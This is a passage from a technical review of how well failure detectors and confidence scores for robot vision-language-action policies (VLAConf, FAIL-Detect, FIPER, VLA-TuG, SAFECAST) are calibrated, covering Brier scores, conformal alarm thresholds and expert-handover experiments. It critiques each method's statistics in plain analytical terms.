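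| Policy and benchmark | Constant | VLAConf, before | VLAConf, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, original LIBERO | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-PRO | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.033 |
| π0.5, original LIBERO | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

Refitting assumes that the operator knows the conditions have changed and has collected labelled rollouts under the new ones. The test can therefore show that the score remains informative, but not that the old probabilities remain correct. They can be far off when the success rate changes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 78% of the original rollouts but in 2.4% of those with changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO. On the changed tasks, a constant forecast of 0.78 would have a Brier score of about 0.6, while a constant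 refitted to them would score 0.023. VLAConf scored 0.0232 there before the first movement, so almost all of its apparent accuracy at that point comes from being refitted to the new success rate.

Zollo and Zemel caution that a low ECE in one setting does not guarantee good calibration in others. They recommend evaluating confidence for the whole combination of model, task and execution. A direct test for VLAConf would be to take the curve fitted on the original suites and score it on the altered ones without refitting.

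VLAConf's halfway scores for OpenVLA-OFT improve on the constant by 34% on the original suites, 73% on LIBERO-PRO and 81% on LIBERO-Plus. The larger gains in altered scenes are puzzling, because a score based on familiarity might be expected to do worse where successful rollouts look unfamiliar too. Elapsed time would remain just as informative in those scenes, so the pattern fits the leakage explanation, but it could also arise if altered scenes make the robot go wrong earlier and more obviously.

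Two of the refitted curves seem to have failed completely. With reworded instructions in LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 failed in 3.4% of rollouts, and VLAConf's halfway ECE and Brier score were both 0.0341, the values produced by predicting certain success on every rollout. The log loss of 0.9415 is also consistent with this. If software caps the forecast at 1 − 10⁻¹², each failure has a log loss of 27.6, and the average over all rollouts is 0.0341 × 27.6, or 0.94. The results for lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus fit the same pattern, with a failure rate of 3.7%, an ECE and Brier score of 0.0371, and a log loss of 1.026. Huang and colleagues attribute the high log losses to a few overconfident failures, but these results suggest that VLAConf predicted certain success on every rollout.

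Platt scaling can produce such forecasts when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 3.4%, a calibration set of 50 contains one or two failures on average. If it contains none, the best-fitting curve always predicts certain success. If it contains two and both have higher scores than all the successes, the curve becomes a step that outputs only 0 or 1. Platt's original procedure guards against this by fitting to less extreme targets. With 48 successes and 2 failures, the targets are 49/50 and 1/4 instead of 1 and 0, so the forecasts at least remain finite on the log-odds scale.

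### One hundred and fifty-one attempts on a real robot

Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on a Franka arm with three tasks. The constant below uses each task's own success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a black table | 48 of 50 | 0.0527 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.1545 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.2713 | 0.250 |

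VLAConf does no better than the constant on any task. Its score on the cup task is low because the robot almost always succeeded, so that score doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence remains informative on the real robot. Averaged over all 151 rollouts, VLAConf scores 0.158, clearly better than the 0.182 of a single constant for all three tasks. But using a separate constant for each task scores 0.146, so knowing which task the robot is doing can explain VLAConf's advantage over the single constant.

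The comparison is somewhat biased against VLAConf because it uses success rates that nobody knew until the experiment was over. An operator who estimated each rate from ten earlier attempts would expect Brier scores of about 0.042, 0.168 and 0.275, and VLAConf's scores are lower on two of the three tasks. With 50 attempts per task, the expected scores would be 0.039, 0.156 and 0.255, and VLAConf would score better only on the duck task, by less than 0.002. The samples are also small. If the towel forecasts were typically 0.15 away from 0.5, the standard error of VLAConf's deficit on that task would be about 0.02, roughly the size of the deficit.

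On the cup task, VLAConf had an ECE of 0.101 although the robot failed only twice. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of this, so most of it must be underconfidence, as with UniVLA on Spatial. One possible reason is that the robot failed more often during calibration.

Huang and colleagues do not state whether the 151 rollouts include those used to fit the Platt curve. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), another failure-detection study that followed *SAFE*, specifies that its calibration rollouts come from the successful test rollouts and are excluded from the test results. A Platt curve fitted on all the rollouts of a task can't have a higher log loss on them than the constant, because it can reproduce the constant. VLAConf's log losses are 0.236, 0.489 and 0.741, compared with 0.168, 0.484 and 0.693 for the constants. So Huang and colleagues can't have fitted a separate curve for each task on exactly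 the rollouts they scored. They may still have included some of the calibration rollouts in the scores, which would make the results slightly too good.

### When to call an expert

The last experiment tests whether the forecasts help decide when to hand control to an expert. Huang and colleagues ran 300 episodes of LIBERO-Goal and allowed expert help in about 10%, 20% or 30% of them. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of episodes (95% interval 85.3 to 91.7). When they used VLAConf to select about 10% of episodes for help, the success rate was 94.7% (92.3 to 97.0).

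| Rule for calling the expert | About 10% help | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| Deep SVDD (distance from typical successes) | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Elapsed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| The task's usual success rate | 89.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Random choice | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

The number of successful episodes rose from 266 to 284 with 30 calls for help. If the other episodes kept their outcomes, at least 18 of the 30 calls must have turned a failure into a success. Since 11% of episodes fail without help, 30 episodes chosen at random would include only about three or four that would have failed.

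VLAConf's success rate fell from 94.7% to 92.0% as expert help rose from 10% to 30%, but the intervals for its three results overlap, so part of the decline may be chance. Calling the expert in every episode gave a success rate of 92.3%, while the expert working alone succeeded in 97.7% of episodes. The handover itself may therefore cause some failures, perhaps because the expert has to continue from wherever the robot stopped.

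This experiment also provides some evidence about the role of elapsed time. Averaged over help rates from 0 to 30%, the success rate was 93.1% with VLAConf, 91.7% with the rule based on time and 89.6% with random choice. The time rule therefore achieved 60% of VLAConf's gain over random choice. At about 10% help, VLAConf was 3.7 points ahead of the time rule, which suggests that its score reflects more than elapsed time. The intervals overlap slightly, though, from 92.3 to 97.0 for VLAConf and from 88.0 to 93.7 for time. A paired interval for the difference would be more informative, because both rules were applied to the same 300 episodes.

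Huang and colleagues caution that the analysis is retrospective. VLAConf's help rates were exactly 10.0%, 20.0% and 30.0%, as they would be if the thresholds had been set after seeing the scores of all 300 episodes. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, and if the scores drift, a threshold meant to trigger help requests in 10% of episodes may trigger them in 5% or 25%.

With a fixed help budget, the results also depend only on the order of the forecasts, so any rescaling that preserved the order would leave them unchanged. To test the probabilities themselves, researchers could derive the threshold from the losses assigned to a call for help and a failure, then measure the total loss on new episodes.

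## Alarm thresholds with guaranteed error rates: another meaning of calibrated

In many robotics papers, "calibrated" describes an alarm, not a probability. A detector is calibrated in this sense if its threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen limit, such as 5% of successful rollouts. Researchers can set such a threshold from about twenty successful rollouts, without any failed ones, and prove that the limit holds on average. However, an operator can't work out from the limit alone how likely the robot is to fail once the alarm sounds.

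### The largest of nineteen scores

The usual method is split conformal prediction. "Split" means that one set of rollouts trains the score and a separate set determines the threshold. With n successful calibration rollouts and a limit α on false alarms, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the finished detector on each rollout and record the highest score it reaches at any step.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
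3. Compute the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new rollout exceeds it.

With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. A new successful rollout sets off the alarm only if its score is higher than all 19. If all 20 rollouts come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so this happens one time in 20.

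With 18 successes, the rank rounds up to 19 but there are only 18 scores, so the method can't support a 5% limit. A 10% limit needs at least 9 successes, and a 1% limit needs 99. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per split in their real-robot tests, which ruled out any limit below about 7%.

The argument assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent attempts by the same policy on the same mix of tasks satisfy this assumption. The assumption fails if someone retrains the policy, changes the lighting or calibrates on easier tasks than the robot will face.

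The argument doesn't require a good score, so meeting a false-alarm limit is no evidence that a detector works. A detector that outputs random numbers would also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over both possible calibration sets and new rollouts, but a laboratory has only one calibration set. The true rate for that set is above 5% if none of its 19 rollouts is among the highest-scoring 5% of all successes, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38. The true rate is above 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14.

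With more rollouts, a researcher can limit the risk that one laboratory's threshold gives too many false alarms, rather than only controlling the average false-alarm rate. If the researcher collects 45 successes and still uses the largest score as the threshold, the chance of a false-alarm rate above 5% falls to 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. However, the threshold is higher, so it misses more failures.

The limit also applies to the average over tasks. If ten tasks are equally common among the successes, a 5% limit allows a false alarm rate of zero on nine of them and 50% on the tenth. An operator who runs only the tenth task would see half of the successful attempts interrupted.

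### Thresholds that change during the rollout

The normal range of scores can depend on the stage of the task. If scores usually rise when the gripper touches an object, a constant threshold has to be high enough to allow for that rise, so it may miss an unusual score earlier. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FAIL-Detect, which uses a threshold that varies with time. The method's scores measure how unusual the robot's observations or actions are compared with successful behaviour.

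To build the threshold, they divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group provides the mean score μ_t at each step t and a scale s_t, which can be larger at steps where scores vary more. For each rollout in the second group, they compute the largest scaled excess over the mean:

D = max over t of (score_t − μ_t)/s_t.

If h is the 1 − α quantile of these values, the threshold at step t is μ_t + h × s_t. Suppose the mean is 2 at the first step and 6 at the second, the scales are 1 and 2, and h = 1.5. The thresholds are then 3.5 and 9, so a score of 5 sets off the alarm at the first step but not at the second.

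Each calibration rollout contributes a single number, D, so the ranking argument still applies, and a new success stays below the whole curve with probability at least 1 − α. Setting a separate 5% threshold at each step would not guarantee this. If the scores at 20 steps were independent, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of successes would cross a threshold at least once. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the real share would be lower, but it could still exceed 5%.

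*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested both approaches with a detector called FIPER. It raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the other measures the entropy of the proposed actions. If each score alone would flag at most 5% of successes, the combination can't flag more, because it only flags runs that both scores would flag.

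The table shows the shares of rollouts flagged, averaged over five simulated and real tasks and over nominal false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. The average limit was 5.5%.

| FIPER's threshold | Successes flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 13% | 59% |
| Curve for the whole rollout, conformal | 16% | 72% |
| Separate quantile at each step | 35% | 91% |

The separate quantiles became the default because they did best on a measure that rewards early detection. The proof covers only the other two, but even these flagged more than twice as many successes as the average limit allowed.

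One likely reason is that the tests included altered scenes, such as blocks of a different size, while all the calibration rollouts came from ordinary ones. Another is that the experiments used the same rollouts to train the novelty score and set the threshold, although FIPER notes that its proof requires the two sets to be disjoint. A network usually gives lower novelty scores to its training rollouts than to new ones, so a threshold set on those rollouts ends up too low. The results don't separate the two causes.

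Xu and colleagues also saw false alarms under changed conditions, on a real robot that folds towels and cleans up spills. When they calibrated on ordinary rollouts and then crumpled the towel or changed its colour, the alarm sometimes flagged most rollouts, including successes. They suggest that successes in the altered scenes were often slow or jerky, which raised their scores. A separate threshold for each condition can correct for this, but the robot must first succeed often enough in that condition to calibrate the threshold.

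### The same alarm at different failure rates

The alarms from a conformal threshold, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores. If we replace every score s with s³, or with any other increasing function of s, the same calibration rollout has the k-th smallest score and the same new rollouts exceed it. The false-alarm limit therefore holds whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities of failure.

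The time-varying curve is slightly different because it uses means and scales. Its alarms don't change if we multiply all scores by a positive constant or add a constant to them, but they may change if we cube the scores. Constructing the curve still doesn't involve comparing scores with failure rates.

As with predictor B, the probability that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate. The next table applies Bayes' rule to a detector that flags 10% of successes and 80% of failures.

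| Base rate of failure | Failures among flagged rollouts | Failures among unflagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

At a base rate of 10%, 1,000 rollouts contain 100 failures and 900 successes. The detector flags 80 of the failures and 90 of the successes, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. At a base rate of 50%, it flags 400 failures and only 50 successes.

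### Weighing a stop against a failure

The earlier stopping examples assumed that a stop always comes in time. Suppose instead that stopping prevents only 80% of failures, that a stop takes two minutes of an operator's time, and that a failure takes ten. If p is the probability of failure without a stop, continuing uses an average of 10p minutes of the operator's time. Stopping uses an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10p minutes, so it is better when 8p is greater than 2, which means p is above 0.25.

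In general, if C is the cost of a stop, F the cost of a failure and r the share of failures that a stop averts, the operator should stop the robot when

p > C/(r × F).

With these times, the detector in the table is useful at a base rate of 10%. Over 1,000 rollouts, the operator makes 170 stops, which take 340 minutes and save 80 × 8 = 640 minutes. At a base rate of 2%, the detector flags 16 failures and 98 successes. The stops take 228 minutes and save only 128 minutes, so the operator would do better to switch the alarm off.

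An operator whose robot handles expensive glassware may lose 100 minutes to each failure. The threshold for stopping a rollout is then a failure probability of 2/(0.8 × 100) = 0.025, or 2.5%. At a base rate of 50%, 18% of unflagged rollouts fail, so this operator should stop every rollout, flagged or not.

With a calibrated probability for each rollout, an operator can choose which alarms to act on. Suppose that the 170 flagged rollouts at a base rate of 10% consist of 70 with a failure probability of 0.9 and 100 with a probability of 0.17. An operator with a threshold of 0.25 would stop only the first 70, which would take 140 minutes and save 63 × 8 = 504 minutes. The net gain would be 364 minutes, compared with 300 for stopping at every alarm. If the time a stop takes or saves changes, the operator can recompute the threshold without collecting more rollouts.

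The formula compares stopping now with never stopping, but an operator can also wait. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and will change at the next step to 0.9 with probability 1/3 or to 0 with probability 2/3. With the original figures, stopping now loses 2.6 minutes on average and never stopping loses 3. Waiting one step, then stopping only if the forecast rises, loses an average of (2 + 0.2 × 9)/3, or about 1.3 minutes. But if the failure can no longer be prevented by then, waiting loses 3 minutes on average, as much as never stopping. The best decision therefore depends on how soon a failure would happen as well as on its probability.

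### When a threshold is the better choice

A laboratory may have only a few failures, either because its policy is good or because failures break things. Nineteen successes are enough to set an alarm threshold with a 5% false-alarm limit, but Platt scaling also needs failures.

The conformal guarantee also holds for small samples and, unlike Platt scaling, doesn't assume a logistic relationship between score and failure rate.

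A false-alarm limit is also less sensitive to the base rate, since it concerns only successes. If the robot starts to fail more often but its successes look the same, the limit still holds, while calibrated probabilities would need correcting. But whatever makes the robot fail more often, such as clutter on the table, may also make its successes look unusual, and then the limit can stop holding.

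The main weakness is that a limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures. Calibrating with successes alone can't limit them, because the share of failures a detector catches depends on what failures look like.

### VLA-TuG: a limit on missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues use failed rollouts to add the missing limit. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that reads the policy's internal activations. A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. Gemini, a commercial vision-language model, marked these moments from video.

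They set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β. The procedure then treats each candidate threshold as unacceptable until the calibration rollouts provide strong evidence that it meets both limits:

1. Count the successes that set off the alarm, and compute the probability of seeing so few if the true false-alarm rate were α.
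2. Count the failures without an early alarm, and compute the probability of seeing so few if the true early-detection rate were β.
3. Accept the threshold only if both probabilities are very small.

VLA-TuG works through 181 candidate thresholds from 40 starting points. To keep the overall risk of accepting a bad threshold at 10% or less, it accepts a threshold only if both probabilities are at most 0.1/40 = 0.0025. It then uses the accepted threshold with the highest early-detection rate on the calibration rollouts, or abstains if it accepted none.

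This is much stricter than the conformal rank. With 80 calibration successes and a 20% false-alarm limit, the conformal threshold leaves 15 of the 80 scores above it. Learn-then-Test accepts a threshold only if at most 6 successes set off the alarm. For a 10% limit, it allows at most one. In return, the limits hold with at least 90% confidence for the calibration set the laboratory has, rather than on average over calibration sets.

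The limits on false alarms and missed failures also give a lower bound on what an alarm means. With base rate π,

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ/(πβ + (1 − π)α).

If 58% of rollouts fail, a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and an early-detection rate of at least 35% guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are correct. If only 10% of rollouts fail, the guarantee drops to 16%. An operator therefore needs a good estimate of the failure rate to use the bound.

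The calibration study used 2,180 rollouts, 1,258 of which failed, of the policy GR00T-N1.7 on 218 simulated tasks from LIBERO-X, an extension of the LIBERO benchmark. For tasks seen in training, it used 65% of the rollouts to train the detector, 15% to decide when to stop training, 10% to set the threshold and 10% for testing. The threshold sets contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

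In a second test, Podolinsky and colleagues evaluated the detector in each run on tasks they had not used to train it or set its threshold. Six runs held out either individual tasks or new combinations of familiar skills. Eight more each held out a whole skill, such as pushing buttons.

### Do the limits hold?

On seen tasks, both of VLA-TuG's limits held in every run it certified. Podolinsky and colleagues compared VLA-TuG with two conformal thresholds, a constant one and a time-varying curve of the kind used in FAIL-Detect and *SAFE*. Across the false-alarm limits tested, the constant threshold met the limit in 57–71% of runs and the curve in 50–79%.

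The constant threshold's result is consistent with conformal prediction's guarantee. The guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets, so individual sets should often exceed the limit. With 80 successes and a 20% limit, theory predicts a true false-alarm rate within the limit for about 55% of calibration sets. The average measured rate was 19.2%, and at all seven limits the average was at most 0.1 percentage points above the limit. Learn-then-Test has a stronger guarantee, which its runs met.

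On unseen tasks, the calibration and test rollouts are no longer exchangeable, so none of the guarantees applies. The table shows how often the false-alarm limit still held. For VLA-TuG, the percentages cover only the certified runs.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection limit | Runs certified | VLA-TuG | Constant conformal | Conformal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
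| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

VLA-TuG's false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of certified runs, and its early-detection limit held in 57–90%. Podolinsky and colleagues put the baselines' share at no more than 21%. At limits of 15% and above, that is correct for the constant threshold, but the conformal curve reached 29%. Both baselines did better at the 10% limit, for which VLA-TuG certified nothing.

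Much of VLA-TuG's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from its safety margin. With a 20% false-alarm limit, its certified runs averaged 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detections on those tasks. The constant conformal threshold with a 10% limit performed almost the same, averaging 15.6% and 35.3% over all 14 runs, and it needed no failures for calibration. However, it offers no guarantee on early detections and no warning when the detector is too weak.

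The ability to abstain is useful. VLA-TuG abstained on 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at limits of 15% and above, whereas a conformal threshold always exists with this many successes. But abstaining also makes the comparison uneven, because VLA-TuG's percentages exclude the runs with the weakest evidence. The samples are also small. Even seven successes in seven runs are compatible with a true rate of about 65%, and six of the 14 runs shared two sets of unseen tasks.

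The lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct ranged from 58% to 71%. It held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70–100% of certified runs on unseen tasks. The 58% bound comes from the row where both limits are 15%. An alarm that sounded at random in 15% of rollouts would meet those limits exactly, and 58% of its alarms would be correct because 58% of rollouts fail. At that setting, 86% of the actual detector's alarms on unseen tasks were correct, but the guarantee would also hold for a detector no better than chance.

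On a real robot arm, the threshold sets were too small for Learn-then-Test, so Podolinsky and colleagues could test only the scores. They averaged the early-detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms at the start of a rollout would average 20%. On an unseen real task, VLA-TuG averaged 25.8% and SAFE's LSTM 25.1%. In simulation with an unseen skill, they averaged 39.0% and 30.1%, respectively.

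### Calibrating on deliberately altered scenes

If changed conditions break the limit, a laboratory can try to include such changes in the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added unrelated objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, then recorded new rollouts of the policy. They used these rollouts to train a SAFE-style detector, to set its conformal curve, or both. For π0 in simulation, the calibration set had 45 successes from ordinary scenes and 53 from altered scenes.

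The tests used LIBERO-Plus and a real Franka arm with further changes, including new objects and different lighting. The table shows F1 averaged over nine false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise the alarm | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
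| SAFE, ordinary scenes only | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered scenes in calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Altered scenes in training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered scenes in both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

Altered scenes improved F1 in every case, but training on them helped more than calibrating on them. For π0 on the real robot, every detector did worse than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores well because about 58% of those rollouts failed, a rate implied by its F1 of 0.732.

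The average also includes limits that few operators would choose, such as a 90% false alarm rate. At the 10% limit, adding altered scenes only to the calibration set raised F1 by 0.074 for π0 in simulation. For the other three policies, the changes were 0.001, 0.008 and −0.006.

Rajaprakash and colleagues found larger gains on a measure they call ROC-AUC when both training and calibration included altered scenes. It rose from 0.327 to 0.447 for π0 in simulation, from 0.594 to 0.801 for OpenVLA, from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the real robot, and from 0.550 to 0.666 for π0-FAST. The gain for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

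These values aren't comparable with the usual AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Rajaprakash and colleagues compute the area from the detection and false-alarm rates at the tested limits, and a constant alarm scores 0. The area appears to cover only the range of false-alarm rates that those limits produce, so it can grow when the thresholds span a wider range, even if the detector is no better at separating failures from successes.

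Neither measure shows whether the false-alarm limit held in the new conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee. At best, the limit applies to new rollouts with the same mix of ordinary and altered scenes as the calibration set. If half the scenes are altered, a 10% limit allows 2% false alarms in ordinary scenes and 18% in altered ones, so an operator who works only in altered scenes could see nearly twice the stated rate.

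When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled every available alteration, including lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with only added objects and reworded instructions. A laboratory that knows where its robot will work can instead calibrate on successful runs from that setting, as Xu and colleagues did with their separate thresholds.
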